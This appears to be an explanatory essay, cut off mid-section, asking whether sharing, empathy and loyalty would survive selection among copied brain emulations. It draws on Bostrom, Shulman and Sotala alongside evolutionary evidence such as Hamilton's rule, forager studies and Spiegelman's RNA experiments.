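# Whether human values can survive a very different technological world, and whether keeping them requires halting evolution

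## The question, its terms and the argument in six premises

Human values are the things people care about for their own sake, including the dispositions behind sharing, empathy and loyalty. A common evolutionary account traces those dispositions to the social life of primates, in which individuals who helped and stood by one another tended to leave more offspring. If the account is right, the dispositions depend on a particular way of living, which technology could end. In a small literature, philosophers and economists ask whether the values would survive that change, and whether people who want to keep them would have to halt evolution or take control of it.

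A woman makes a stew and takes half of it to a friend who has lost his job. She gives up a dinner or two because she is fond of him, and he may do the same for her one day. If engineers scanned her brain and ran a million software copies of her, each would have her memories and her fondness for her friends. Instead of food, each copy would need computer time, which it would rent with money it earned by working. When one copy couldn't make its rent, another would give it a few seconds of the time it had paid for. A copy that was somewhat less fond of its friends would give nothing and use those seconds to run a duplicate of itself. If the gift never came back to the giver in any form, the less fond copies would slowly displace the others without anyone having chosen that outcome.

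The rent matters because it leaves a copy no money to spare. Shulman (2010) explains in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* that new copies keep appearing as long as a copy earns more than its hardware costs, and that in a perfectly competitive market this goes on until wages only just cover the rent. This follows the general pattern of Malthusian competition, in which numbers grow until the typical competitor earns only enough to keep existing. A copy in that position can't afford a habit that brings it nothing, as a person with a salary and a full fridge can.

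### Selection

The warm copies undergo selection, which needs variants, some inheritance from one generation to the next, and a difference in how fast the variants multiply. The difference can be tiny. If copies that share leave 99 successors for every 100 that the others leave, the ratio of sharers to non-sharers halves in 69 rounds of copying and drops to a hundredth of its starting value in about 460.

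Customs, firms, states and software can vary, be passed on and multiply, as genes do. Children learn customs from their parents, communities differ in their customs, and some customs lead to more children. *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) gives the example of the Hutterites, an Anabaptist sect that opposes all birth control and sees a large family as a blessing; the average Hutterite woman had nine children, and the sect grew accordingly. Firms and states multiply by growing and by being imitated. Software fits the pattern better than any of these, since a computer can copy a program without error. Bostrom points out that selection would still have variation to act on, because new variants would arise as minds learn, install new capacities or swap parts with one another.

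He uses "fitness function" to mean the rule that determines which variants multiply. It depends partly on nature and partly on laws, customs and other people's attitudes. A tax on childless couples or a law against copying oneself would change it.

### Uploading

An upload is a human mind running as software that emulates a scanned brain. The process is called whole brain emulation, and some writers call an upload an "em". In Bostrom's outline, technicians freeze a brain, slice it and scan the slices. Software then rebuilds a three-dimensional map of the neurons and the strengths of their connections, and a large computer runs the map using models of how neurons behave. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, also mentions a slower route, in which artificial parts replace the brain piece by piece.

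Emulation is a stricter term than simulation. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reserves it for a model that produces the brain's outputs through the same internal causes. The report contrasts this with a language model trained on somebody's diary, which can imitate her style but will most likely make up a childhood memory if a user asks about one she never wrote down. An emulation would find the memory or report that it has none. The "digital twin" of the human brain that Stanford announced in November 2026 is a simulation by that standard, because the team plans to train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people (The Transmitter, *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human*, 2026). The distinction matters for the woman with the stew because an emulation of her would share for the reasons she shares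 now, and selection might remove those reasons.

Nobody is close to emulating a human brain. Zanichelli and colleagues found that complete wiring maps, or connectomes, existed only for small animals such as the roundworm *C. elegans* and the fruit fly. The largest human sample mapped at that resolution was about a cubic millimetre of cortex, less than a millionth of the brain, and only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons had been fully checked. No method had recorded the individual spikes of more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once. In October 2026 Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, turned one fly's wiring into a network of 172,433 simulated neurons, left the parameters untuned and connected the network to a simulated body. The simulated fly reached 95 per cent of 32 odour sources, against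 18 per cent when they shuffled which neurons connect to which. In November Muñoz Arias (2026), in *The cyborg fly*, ran two fly connectomes and got reflexes, rhythms and steering signals, but no coordinated six-legged walking or stable flight. Muñoz Arias also rebuilt a published odour-following fly that used the same wiring map and body model, and traced its success to a hand-written rule that took a single number from the network. So even for a fly, running the wiring diagram as it stands produces fragments of behaviour.

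Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* forecasts that a human brain will probably run on a computer within the next few decades, but not within the next few years. *Everything and More*, a paper in the *Journal of Philosophy*, is more sceptical, because nobody knows what level of detail a mind depends on. Emulation is a very large engineering job if copying the wiring is enough, but it is much less clear how to do it if the chemistry of neurons matters too. The paper also separates belief, which seems to depend on the role a mental state plays, from experiences such as seeing green, which seem to depend less on that role, so an upload might bring its neighbour stew without feeling anything.

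This doubt weakens the evolutionary argument less than one might expect. Shulman sets aside whether emulations have inner lives, since an emulation that works like a person can take a person's job whether or not it feels anything. Shulman's Oxford seminar of January 2010, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, covered intelligent software in general. Competition of this kind requires minds that are easy to copy and good at their work, and brain scanning is one way to produce them. Whether those minds are conscious matters later, in judging whether the outcome is bad.

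### What would count as survival

Whether sharing survives depends on what we mean by sharing. It can be a disposition, such as the woman's pull towards a friend in trouble, a practice, such as giving away food or computer time, or an ideal that people endorse on reflection, however badly they live up to it. The human universals listed in *Technology will destroy human nature* (Sotala 2012) include all three: empathy is a disposition, cooperation is a practice, and "generosity admired" is an ideal.

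The practice of generosity, the disposition to be generous and the praise of generosity can easily exist without one another. A welfare office can keep feeding people even if its staff feel nothing for them. A copy of a person with no spare time may keep the disposition but never act on it. A population can go on praising generosity long after it has stopped being generous, or stay generous after it has stopped praising generosity. Evidence about one of the three therefore settles little about the others, and most of the evolutionary evidence concerns dispositions.

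The answer also depends on how much survival one asks for. The weakest test is that a value still exists somewhere, a harder one is that it is common, and the hardest is that people or uploads who hold it control a good part of the world's wealth, energy and matter. Bostrom gives the example of eudaemonic agents, beings that keep consciousness and pursue worthwhile activities for their own sake, even though this makes them somewhat less efficient. More efficient rivals might take everything they own and drive them extinct. Or the eudaemonic agents might live on forever in undiminished numbers while their share of the population and its wealth shrinks towards nothing. Bostrom counts the second outcome as a disaster too, because the rivals would use up space, sunlight and matter that could have gone to better purposes. Someone who asks only that kindness exist somewhere can accept all of his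 reasoning without much worry.

### How the argument developed

The economist Robin Hanson published an analysis of a world with cheap uploads in 1994. Bostrom circulated a draft of his paper in 2001 and published it in 2004. He challenged the comfortable view that evolution, having produced minds, knowledge and rising incomes, will continue in a good direction. He imagined two futures, one in which minds hand over their functions to outside modules until no consciousness is left, and one of endless drudgery. He predicted neither, writing that there is no strong reason for or against taking such a course as the default, and recommended agnosticism.

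Shulman took up that warning in 2010 and added that competition among copies would favour superorganisms, groups of related uploads whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. He argued that such groups might be able to enforce a global order that limits competition. Hanson replied in a long post, *Shulman On Superorgs*.

Sotala dropped the agnosticism in a 2012 essay. The essay starts from Sol Spiegelman's 1967 experiment, in which viral RNA that only needed to replicate lost most of its length, and treats human nature as similarly held in place by constraints. Humans occupy a narrow region in a large space of possible minds, and each constraint that technology loosens lets other minds expand in a new direction. Sotala lists six such constraints in rough order of severity. People cannot yet find and carry out the perfect strategy for all their desires, merge their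 minds, rewrite their wants, build superintelligent machines, outsource all their thinking, or copy the best workers. Some of these bear directly on the stew. Merged minds have no separate friend to feed, a mind that can rewrite its wants can delete a burdensome sympathy, and an employer who can copy workers need not copy the generous ones.

A comment from the neuroscientist Randal Koene influenced Sotala. Koene's abstract, *Embracing competitive developments*, describes a universe under "Universal Darwinism", with competition and selection at every scale. Koene drew the opposite practical lesson, that people should pursue uploading so that the patterns of their minds can compete.

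Sotala later condensed the reasoning while planning an academic paper on it. Organisms adapt to the regularities of their environment, and some of those regularities are constraints that force them to develop burdensome adaptations, as cold forces polar bears to grow thick fur. If the Arctic warmed permanently, bears would lose the fur or be replaced by animals that never had it. Many basic features of human nature may be similar adaptations. Separate personal identity, for example, may exist only because brains cannot link up directly. When technology removes such constraints, the features become burdens, and beings without them do better. The plan also allowed that some of the change might be good, which is milder than the essay's ending, where Sotala expects humanity to vanish eventually, "possibly within my lifetime, if we're unlucky". This is more a shift in tone than a revision, and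 the essay remains on his site without a correction.

### The six premises

These writers all rely on most of the following argument, though none sets it out in quite this form. The first four premises make a forecast, the fifth is a value judgment about it, and the sixth concerns the remedy. A reader can accept the forecast without accepting the last two premises.

1. Sharing, empathy and loyalty exist because they paid in the social life of primates. This is a claim about dispositions. It reaches ideals only indirectly, since people also take their ideals from argument, religion and law.

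2. When the conditions under which a trait paid disappear, selection wears the trait away. The polar bear's fur is costly, and that is why it would go. A trait that costs nothing could linger. Timing matters as well: Bostrom notes that people today come nowhere near maximising their number of offspring (few men queue at sperm banks), so a mismatch between evolved desires and present conditions can last for generations.

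3. Uploading and digital competition remove those conditions. Primates who share have bodies that go hungry, breed slowly, meet the same partners again and cannot read or edit one another's minds. Uploads would lack the hunger and the slow breeding, and might lack the privacy. They could well go on meeting the same partners.

4. Nothing in the new setting rewards the same values. The argument is most exposed at this point, because a single reliable reward for kindness would break the premise. Bostrom admits that minds of roughly human design might turn out to be the most efficient ones after all. Shulman's superorganisms are themselves a case in which loyalty pays handsomely, though it is loyalty to a lineage and includes consent to one's own deletion.

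5. The change would be a loss. Bostrom has no quarrel with silicon as such; what he fears is a rich and busy world with nobody in it whose welfare counts, or one whose inhabitants only toil. A world of conscious, contented beings who simply care about other things than we do would be a harder case.

6. Only stopping or steering selection prevents the loss, and that takes a singleton or a superorganism. A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level, which need not be a world government. Bostrom thinks nothing smaller will do, because a country that taxed efficiency to protect worthwhile lives would fall behind countries that did not. Shulman suggests that superorganisms could supply the trustworthy police such an order needs. Sotala accepts the diagnosis and doubts the cure: a singleton might work, he writes, but he expects all such efforts to fail.

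## How sharing, empathy and loyalty evolved

People give food away, even though a gene that leads them to do so ought to become rarer, since the food goes to somebody else's children. According to premise 1, they do so because, among social primates, giving helped the giver leave more descendants. Biologists know several ways this could have happened. Each depends on different circumstances, such as having relatives nearby or meeting the same people again, and technology might remove some of these circumstances but not others.

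### Kinship

In 1964 the biologist William Hamilton showed that a gene can spread by causing its carrier to help others who carry copies of it. Selection favours a helpful act when rB > C. Here C is the number of offspring the helper forgoes, B is the number the recipient gains, and r is their relatedness, which measures how much more likely the recipient is than a random member of the population to carry the same version of the gene. Suppose a woman forgoes one child so that her full sister, with r = 0.5, can raise three more. Then C = 1, B = 3 and rB = 1.5, which is greater than C, so a gene for such help spreads. For a half-sister, with r = 0.25, rB is only 0.75 and the gene declines. With these values of B and C, the gene spreads only if r is greater than one third.

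Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011), in *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, used simulated robots, so they could set relatedness (r), cost (C) and benefit (B) themselves. Each robot pushed food items to a white wall, and one output of its small neural network determined whether it kept the credit or split it among the other seven robots in its group. The team bred populations of 200 groups for 500 generations, testing every combination of five levels of r and five ratios of C/B 20 times. Sharing became nearly universal wherever r was greater than C/B and nearly vanished wherever it was smaller. The robots had 33 genes and nothing anyone would call affection, so Hamilton's rule can explain why helping spreads without explaining what a helper feels.

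The three numbers are much harder to measure in wild animals. Hatchwell, Gullett and Adams (2014), in *Helping in cooperatively breeding long-tailed tits*, estimated them for a small bird in a Sheffield valley. Predators destroy 72 per cent of the nests there, and some parents that lose a brood late in the season feed another pair's chicks. The average relatedness between helper and chicks was only 0.16. Even so, after discounting for relatedness, helping added 0.0479 units of reproductive success and took away 0.0287, so Hamilton's condition held by a clear margin.

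The estimate of how much helping reduces survival depends on an unproven assumption. Helpers and failed parents who had no relative to help were equally likely to survive to the next year, at 56 per cent. Helping appears to reduce survival only if one assumes that the second group included many weak birds that lowered its average. Hatchwell and colleagues give reasons for assuming this, since birds that had a relative to help but didn't do so survived only 24 per cent of the time.

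Biologists still disagree about how widely Hamilton's rule applies. Van Veelen writes in *The general version of Hamilton's rule* (2025) that biologists do agree that the classical version works when the effects of helping are independent and add up. He derives a family of more general rules for cases where the value of one individual's help depends on what others do. Human hunting is often such a case, because two people may be able to kill an animal that neither could kill alone. In the broadest form of the rule, discussed in *The inclusive fitness controversy*, relatedness (r) can be positive even between individuals who aren't family, as long as help goes disproportionately to carriers of the same gene. This matters for the later discussion of copied minds.

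### Repeated exchange, reputation and choice of partners

Kinship can't explain why someone makes a stew for a friend. In 1971 the biologist Robert Trivers proposed that helping unrelated individuals can benefit the helper if they return the favour. Suppose that each time one person helps another, the helper loses 1 and the other person gains 3, and that after every meeting two people have a probability w of meeting again. Two people who always help each other each gain 2 per meeting, over an average of 1/(1 − w) meetings. Someone who never helps gains 3 once, and then the partner stops helping. Mutual help does better if 2/(1 − w) > 3, or w > 1/3. More generally, if the helper loses C and the other person gains B, the condition is w > C/B, which is Hamilton's rule with the chance of meeting again in place of relatedness.

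Reputation extends reciprocity to people who may never meet twice. If I help you and a third person hears of it, that person may help me. The mathematical biologist Martin Nowak compared several such rules in 2006 and gave the condition for this one as q > C/B, where q is the probability of knowing another person's past conduct. In these simple models, which leave out mistakes and lies, a new environment would remove the advantage of helping if it made w or q small enough.

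People can also leave a bad partner and look for a better one. When they can choose, people known to be generous get offers, while those known to be stingy are left to hunt alone. In *Passions Within Reason* (1988), the economist Robert Frank added that real feeling might then serve people better than calculation. Someone who stays loyal only while it benefits them is unreliable in a crisis, so people look for signs of attachment that are hard to fake. On Frank's account, warmth benefits us because others can judge our feelings, though imperfectly, from our faces and our past conduct.

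The best test of the repeated-meetings idea among foragers comes from the Agta, who hunt and gather in the Philippines. For *Camp stability predicts patterns of hunter–gatherer cooperation*, Smith, Dyble and colleagues (2016) asked households in six camps at the end of each day who they had given food to and received food from. In three camps the giving was clearly reciprocal. Membership in those camps was also more stable on average, at 0.57 on a scale from 0 (complete turnover) to 1 (nobody came or went), compared with 0.28 in the other three. But the reciprocal camps were also twice as large, and one of them was less stable than one of the non-reciprocal camps, so a study of six camps can't establish whether stability explains the reciprocity.

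The team therefore ran games with 290 adults in 18 camps. Each player saw photographs of themselves and up to ten camp-mates, received one token fewer than there were photographs, and placed the tokens one by one on the pictures. Each token was worth 125 grams of rice. Players kept 62.6 per cent of their tokens on average, but camp averages ranged from 26.8 to 100 per cent. For the 11 camps with stability records, the statistical model predicts that a camp whose membership never changed would give away 67.7 percentage points more than one whose membership changed completely. The size of the effect is uncertain because no real camp was at either extreme, and generosity may also help some camps stay together.

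In a second game, players could take tokens from other people's pictures, and they took more in unstable camps. They took mainly from neighbours and from people who had more, whereas in the giving game they favoured kin and people who gave to them. Anthropologists call this kind of taking "demand sharing". Food reaches the hungry either way, so sharing can continue after circumstances stop rewarding a disposition to give.

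The two forms also overlap. *Reciprocity on Demand* (Schnegg, 2015) describes communities in north-western Namibia where anyone may demand food from anyone and usually gets it. But people mostly ask their neighbours, which creates a network of highly reciprocal pairs. Children of the Hadza, foragers in Tanzania, share in a similar pattern. *Food Sharing among Hadza Hunter-Gatherer Children* (Crittenden and Zes, 2015) found some bias towards kin, but most pairs who shared did so in both directions, whether or not they were related, and older children shared more.

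### What other apes share

If human sharing began in the social life of primates, our nearest relatives should share too, and they do. Adults share food in every ape species, according to the review *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature*, but the owner usually lets another animal take some rather than offering it. The owner hands food over in only 1 to 4 per cent of the sharing observed among chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans, and nobody has reported gorillas doing so.

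Benozio, House and Tomasello (2023), in *Apes reciprocate food positively and negatively*, tested whether ten chimpanzees and two bonobos would return food for food. Each ape chose between an option that fed both itself and a neighbour and one that fed only itself. At first the apes had no preference. The researchers then rigged the apparatus so that, before the ape's turn, a partner seemed to choose either the generous option or the selfish one twice in a row. After a generous partner, the apes chose the generous option about 75 to 80 per cent of the time, and after a selfish partner they chose it less often than they had at first.

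When 48 four-year-olds played a similar game with sweets, 20 of 24 repaid a generous partner and 22 of 24 refused a selfish one. The apes' refusals were weaker. Benozio and colleagues conclude that apes start cooperation as we do but don't protect it from cheats as we do. Twelve apes is a small sample for that conclusion, and their positive result only just passed the usual statistical threshold (p = 0.04). The children also heard their partner announce each choice, which may have strengthened their reactions.

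In experiments that Benozio and colleagues discuss, chimpanzees gave food to a partner who had apparently taken a risk for them, but not to a chimpanzee they had only watched being kind to someone else. If this holds up, repeated exchange is old and reputation is largely a human addition. Language probably helped reputation develop, since gossip lets people learn about acts they never saw.

### Bullies and coalitions

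A strong chimpanzee can take food from a weaker one, so sharing between equals needs some check on the strong. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm argued that coalitions provide it. In *Hierarchy in the Forest* (1999) he described how members of mobile forager bands deal with a man who tries to dominate them. They laugh at him and ignore his orders, and if that fails they move away, expel him or, in extreme cases, kill him. Acting against a bully alone is dangerous, but when five people with spears act together, each runs a small risk. Boehm called the result a reverse dominance hierarchy, in which ordinary members jointly dominate anyone who tries to lead by force. He later argued that generations of such punishment selected against aggressive bullies and favoured people with enough conscience to control themselves.

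Bargaining theory supports the same conclusion. When two parties dispute something divisible, one solution splits it in proportion to their power, so equally powerful parties get equal shares. Without rough equality of power, this reason for fairness disappears. Such equality is fragile even among humans. The fishing societies of North America's north-west coast lived by foraging, yet they had chiefs and slaves. Boehm has good evidence for equality as a way of life among mobile bands, but his account of its genetic effects is much harder to test, because nobody can count how many bullies a Pleistocene band killed or how many children those bullies left.

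### Rival histories of empathy

Primatologist Frans de Waal thought that empathy was much older than these bands and began with parental care in mammals, since a mother who responds to her infant's distress raises more young than one who doesn't. In his account, its core is the simple spread of feeling from one animal to another, on which larger-brained animals build concern for others and eventually an understanding of their situation. His best-known evidence is that chimpanzee bystanders often put an arm round the loser of a fight to console it. An ape gives up little by comforting another, which may be why apes offer comfort more readily than food.

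In *Mothers and Others* (2009), anthropologist Sarah Blaffer Hrdy asked why humans share and empathise so much more than chimpanzees. Human children depend on others for food for many years, and a forager mother often has several dependent children at once, too many to feed alone. Grandmothers, fathers, siblings and neighbours help, whereas chimpanzee mothers rarely let anyone else hold a newborn. A human infant who is good at reading and charming several carers is more likely to survive. Hrdy thinks that selection under shared care made our ancestors attentive to other minds before they had large brains or complex language.

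The psychologist Michael Tomasello argued instead that the decisive change was in foraging. When our ancestors came to depend on food they could get only by working together, each had a stake in the partner's welfare. If a hunter can eat only when his partner can hunt, he benefits when the partner recovers from an injury. This stake plays the same role as relatedness in Hamilton's rule. Tomasello argued that later, as groups grew and competed, people began to identify with a whole group and its norms. In his account, sharing food mainly served to keep a needed partner, whereas in Boehm's it depended on a coalition that stopped the strongest from taking the food.

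The processes that Hrdy, Tomasello and Boehm describe may all have occurred, but their accounts differ over which came first and what sustains the values. If Hrdy is right, a world without helpless children would lack what used to support empathy. If Tomasello is right, the values depend on people needing one another to make a living, which they might do with or without bodies. The evidence doesn't show which account is right, partly because behaviour leaves few fossils and partly because living foragers show all of these patterns at once.

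A more deflationary account is that empathy itself gave no evolutionary advantage. *Human Values Are Contingent*, an online supplement to a book about superintelligent AI, suggests as a guess that early humans needed to predict friends and rivals and used their own brains as a template. It suggests that pretending to be somebody else affected their own feelings, and that this is why we wince when another person drops a rock on a toe. The essay also describes friendship as a distant echo of the need for allies. It cites no experiment to support this account, which fits poorly with the view that empathy takes little effort and that mothers have good reason to feel it. But the account does expose a weakness in premise 1. If empathy is a by-product, the advantage came from predicting people, and a mind that could predict them in some other way would never have needed to feel anything.

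### Loyalty and conflict between groups

Loyalty to a group is harder to explain than loyalty to a friend, because a member who hangs back in a fight still shares in the victory. Supporters of group selection answer that groups with many loyal members beat groups with few. Suppose one group of 100 has 90 loyal members and another group of 100 has 10, and the first grows to 200 while the second stays the same size. Because shirkers do better within each group, loyal members fall from 90 to 88 per cent of the first and from 10 to 8 per cent of the second, but their share of the two groups combined rises from 50 to 61 per cent. This advantage continues only if groups keep differing in their share of loyal members, for example because successful groups split and replace the others.

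Since George Williams's criticism in 1966, many biologists have doubted that group selection happens often enough to explain loyalty. Individuals reproduce and die much faster than groups form and die out, and marriage between neighbouring bands makes them genetically similar. Critics add that loyal members who cluster together are by definition related in Hamilton's sense, so group selection is kin selection calculated differently. Defenders such as the economist Samuel Bowles reply that prehistoric warfare was deadly enough to give loyal groups an advantage. Others argue that selection acts on groups' customs, which can differ far more between neighbours than genes do because newcomers adopt local ways.

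Caleiro (2021), in *Altruism*, observes that many accounts explain cooperation inside a group by its conflict with outsiders, and looks for ways altruism could spread more widely. If the conflict account is right, loyalty depends partly on having an enemy, and some of what premise 1 describes is nothing to be sentimental about. Repeated exchange among friends would have produced a loyalty that needs no enemy, and people appear to have both kinds.

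### Sixty societies

Lists of universals like the one in *Technology will destroy human nature* often go back to the anthropologist Donald Brown's book *Human Universals* (1991), which contains no data to support them. For *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (2019), Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse collected data by searching the ethnographies of 60 societies, chosen to represent humanity as well as possible, for moral judgments about seven forms of cooperation from game theory: helping family, helping one's group, returning favours, bravery, respect for superiors, dividing disputed goods and respecting property. Coders read 3,460 paragraphs and found 962 judgments, of which 961 were that the cooperative act was good. The exception came from the Chuuk of Micronesia, some of whom admired open theft as a show of dominance.

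The near-perfect score is less impressive than it looks. The coders counted a bare mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" as approval, and such phrases already imply praise. Two of the three coders were also authors. It is still impressive that nobody found a society in which betraying one's group or neglecting one's family is simply a virtue, although the average society had evidence for only 4.4 of the seven rules.

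The evidence supports loyalty better than sharing or empathy. In an older cross-cultural sample that Curry and colleagues cite, loyalty to the local community was at least moderate in 77 of 83 cultures, and loyalty to the wider society in 60 of 84. One would expect this drop if loyalty evolved in small groups. The coders found plenty of praise for sharing but often couldn't tell whether the recipients were kin, friends or people in general, so they left most of it out. Empathy isn't among the seven rules because the theory treats "care" as too broad a term.

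The study also concerns ideals, which can be universal without being innate. People who live together face the same problems everywhere, and they may keep inventing the same answers. Curry and colleagues allow for this by describing morality as a collection of biological and cultural solutions. Their list also includes respect for superiors, so equality between adults, which Boehm's foragers defend fiercely, is hardly the only natural human ideal.

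### The conditions

The table lists what each value seems to have depended on as it evolved. The ratings are judgments based on the accounts above. Only the effect of repeated meetings on sharing has much direct evidence among human foragers, and that evidence is correlational.

| Condition | Sharing | Empathy | Loyalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can copy a body | Strong: a good partner is costly to replace, so feeding one pays | Strong: a dead child or partner is gone for good | Strong: a proven ally has no duplicate |
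| Nobody can read a mind directly | Mixed: a record of giving stands in for proof of good will | Strong: people use their own feelings to guess at others' | Mixed: hidden betrayal makes tested friends valuable, but readable minds could make promises safer |
| People meet repeatedly | Strong: favours can come back | Weak: people also wince for strangers | Strong: allies need time to prove themselves |
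| Power is roughly equal | Strong: the strong can otherwise just take | Weak: parents feel for helpless infants | Mixed: friends need it, but followers are loyal to chiefs too |
| People share risks | Strong: today's lucky hunter is hungry next week | Moderate: a partner's injury threatens one's own meals | Strong: common dangers and enemies bind a group |
| Reproduction is slow | Moderate: children need food from several adults for years | Strong: long childhoods reward attentive carers | Moderate: long lives give alliances time to pay |

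Some of these conditions can substitute for one another. Close kin can help each other without expecting anything back, and the prospect of a good reputation can encourage people to help someone they won't meet again. Losing one condition may therefore weaken a value without ending it.

### Evolutionary cause and present motive

The main objection to premise 1 is that it confuses why a disposition evolved with what a person cares about now. Biologists call the first the ultimate cause of a behaviour and the second part of its proximate cause. *Critical issues in experimental studies of prosociality in non-human species* describes intense debate about both, even for food sharing in animals. The woman with the stew wants her friend to eat. She isn't secretly calculating whether sharing will bring her more descendants or future meals. Adoptive parents love children who carry none of their genes,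 and learning about Hamilton's rule doesn't make them love those children less.

A disposition can also extend beyond the cases in which it is beneficial. A substantial proportion of the helpers that Hatchwell and colleagues watched fed unrelated chicks and gained nothing by it. Selection had favored a rule that benefits the birds on average but often fails to in particular cases. Human dispositions are similarly imprecise, and humans can also reason about them. The philosopher Peter Singer argued in *The Expanding Circle* (1981) that once people defend their conduct with reasons that others could accept, they find it hard to explain why suffering should count in their own band but not in the next one. People now give blood to strangers and send money to famine victims on other continents, which no forager could have done.

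We don't know how secure that extension is. *Human Values Are Contingent* ties the widening of concern to a particular history, in which Christian belief in the equality of souls helped to end most slavery, and argues that nobody knows whether people would have ended it without that belief. But abolition also had political and economic causes, and one history can't show that no other route existed. Still, the example shows that ideals can extend beyond the band, and that they may need institutions and beliefs that genes don't supply.

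The objection defeats a cynical reading of premise 1, on which people care about each other only for gain, but it gives much less reason to think selection will stop. A variant that feels a little less sympathy can multiply faster whether or not anyone ever felt sympathy in order to multiply, just as the robots stopped sharing although they never had motives. (Whether an evolutionary origin casts doubt on moral beliefs is a separate question, for ethics.) The gap between cause and motive does provide time, since people who love their friends won't stop on the day friendship no longer helps them reproduce. It also lets values pass on through teaching, since people can teach an ideal to children who have no special inclination toward it.

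Premise 1 holds up best for sharing with kin and regular partners, where the theory is clear and the field evidence, though patchy, fits it. It is plausible for loyalty, though it is unclear how much loyalty evolved through friendship and how much through war. It is weaker for empathy, because empathy may have been useful in itself, as de Waal and Hrdy believed, or may have been a by-product of something else that was useful. "The social life of primates" is also the wrong period for some of these traits, since empathy probably began with mammalian parenthood and generous sharing between equals is found mostly among human foragers. Evolution gave people a capacity to care and a tendency to direct it at certain people and things, and culture and argument have been changing whom and what they care about ever since.

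## What happens to traits and values when their conditions disappear

According to premise 2, selection gradually removes a trait once the conditions that made it advantageous have gone. Biologists study such cases as relaxed selection, which Lahti, Johnson and colleagues define in *Relaxed selection in the wild* (2009) as the weakening or removal of a source of selection that had been important in maintaining a trait. They think relaxation makes loss more probable, but the outcome is often less clear than in ordinary cases of evolution. In Trinidad, for example, biologists moved guppies into streams without a common parasite, expecting them to lose their resistance to it. The guppies' descendants became more resistant, perhaps because resistance came with some other trait that selection favoured in the new streams.

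### Decay and removal

A trait that no longer helps can decay because selection no longer removes the mutations that damage it. If the trait also leaves its carriers with fewer offspring, selection removes the trait itself, which is much faster. Suppose a disabling mutation hits one in 100,000 copies of a gene each generation. If nothing opposes these mutations, half the copies still work after about 69,000 generations, which for humans is nearly two million years. If the working gene instead reduces its carriers' offspring by one per cent, the ratio of carriers to non-carriers halves in about 1,900 years. A disposition such as sympathy depends on many genes, so some damage would show sooner than in the first calculation, but selection against a small disadvantage would still work much faster than decay.

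*The persistence and evolutionary consequences of vestigial behaviours*, a review of behaviours that have outlived their use, reports that in asexual insects and their relatives, females have lost more of their sexual traits than males have. According to the review, this is because the traits probably reduce the females' fitness, while males are so rare that selection hardly affects theirs. It concludes that a useless behaviour that does little harm can survive in reduced form for many generations.

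The woman with the stew loses what she gives away. Sympathy that never leads to a gift takes almost nothing from her, and praising generosity takes even less. If premise 2 is right, selection should first weaken the link between feeling and giving. People could still feel sympathy and praise generosity long after they had stopped giving.

### Replicators with nothing to do but copy

Sotala's main example is Sol Spiegelman's work on the RNA of Qβ, a virus that infects bacteria. Inside a bacterium, this RNA has to carry instructions for the virus's protein coat and for part of the enzyme that copies it. Mills, Peterson and Spiegelman (1967), in *An Extracellular Darwinian Experiment with a Self-Duplicating Nucleic Acid Molecule*, supplied the enzyme and the raw materials in a test tube, so a strand needed only the parts the enzyme recognises. They let the RNA multiply for 20 minutes, moved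 a little to a fresh tube and repeated this, gradually shortening the interval to five minutes to favour the strands that copied fastest.

After the fourth transfer the team found no more RNA that could infect bacteria. By the 74th, the strands had lost 83 per cent of their length. Synthesis ran 2.6 times as fast as with the original RNA, and each copy needed 17 per cent as much material, so the number of strands grew about 15 times as fast.

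*Technology will destroy human nature* gives different figures, with the RNA shrinking from 4,500 bases to 220 in 74 generations. But 74 is the number of transfers between tubes, not generations. The team moved 0.02 ml out of each 0.25 ml tube, so the RNA had to double between three and four times in every tube to make up for the dilution, or roughly 270 times over the whole experiment.

Sotala's final length of 218 units is also wrong. Levisohn and Spiegelman (1969), in *Further Extracellular Darwinian Experiments with Replicating RNA Molecules*, put it at 550 of an original 3,600 units, and the National Library of Medicine's *RNA Replicase and Spiegelman's "Little Monster," 1961-1969* gives 470 of 3,300. (The full genome has 4,217, according to *The Three Faces of Riboviral Spontaneous Mutation*, so the early estimates of its length were low.) *Viruses and Evolution*, a scholarly article,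 also gives a final length of 218, reached in 74 generations.

The number 218 seems to describe a different molecule. *Evidence for De Novo Production of Self-Replicating and Environmentally Adapted RNA Structures* (Sumper and Luce, 1975) describes a strand of that length as a type that appears when the enzyme and raw materials are left together with no RNA added. Sceptics suspected contamination by stray strands. Sumper and Luce replied that, when raw materials were kept scarce, about five strands were enough to start growth, whereas tubes without added RNA produced none. If they were right, the famous 220-base monster did not come from a virus or shrink from any longer strand.

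The corrected numbers still support Sotala's point, since the virus lost most of its genome once that genome had no use. His essay leaves out the later experiments, in which Levisohn and Spiegelman kept one of the four building blocks of RNA in short supply. After 50 transfers in all, they had a strand that doubled in 1.16 minutes under those conditions, compared with 1.81 minutes for an earlier fast copier of about the same length. They also bred a strand that doubled twice as fast as its parent in the presence of a poison. RNA that only had to multiply could therefore acquire new abilities when conditions in the test tube favored them.

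The ecologist Thomas Ray found something similar in Tierra, a virtual computer he built around 1990 in which short programs copy themselves with occasional errors and compete for memory and processor time. He started with a program of 80 instructions. In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991), he reported that parasites of 45 instructions soon appeared, which had lost the copying routine and used their neighbours' instead. Hosts that resisted the parasites evolved next, followed by programs that captured the parasites' processor time. Some of the later programs could copy themselves only in groups, until cheats invaded the groups. The smallest program that could reproduce unaided had 22 instructions and copied itself in 146 steps, compared with 839 for the ancestor.

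Shrinking wasn't inevitable in Tierra either. Ray could choose how much processor time a program received for its size, and programs grew when his rule favoured long ones. Both experiments suggest that replicators lose whatever their surroundings don't reward. Applying this to kindness requires knowing what a digital economy would reward, which premise 4 covers.

### Cave fish

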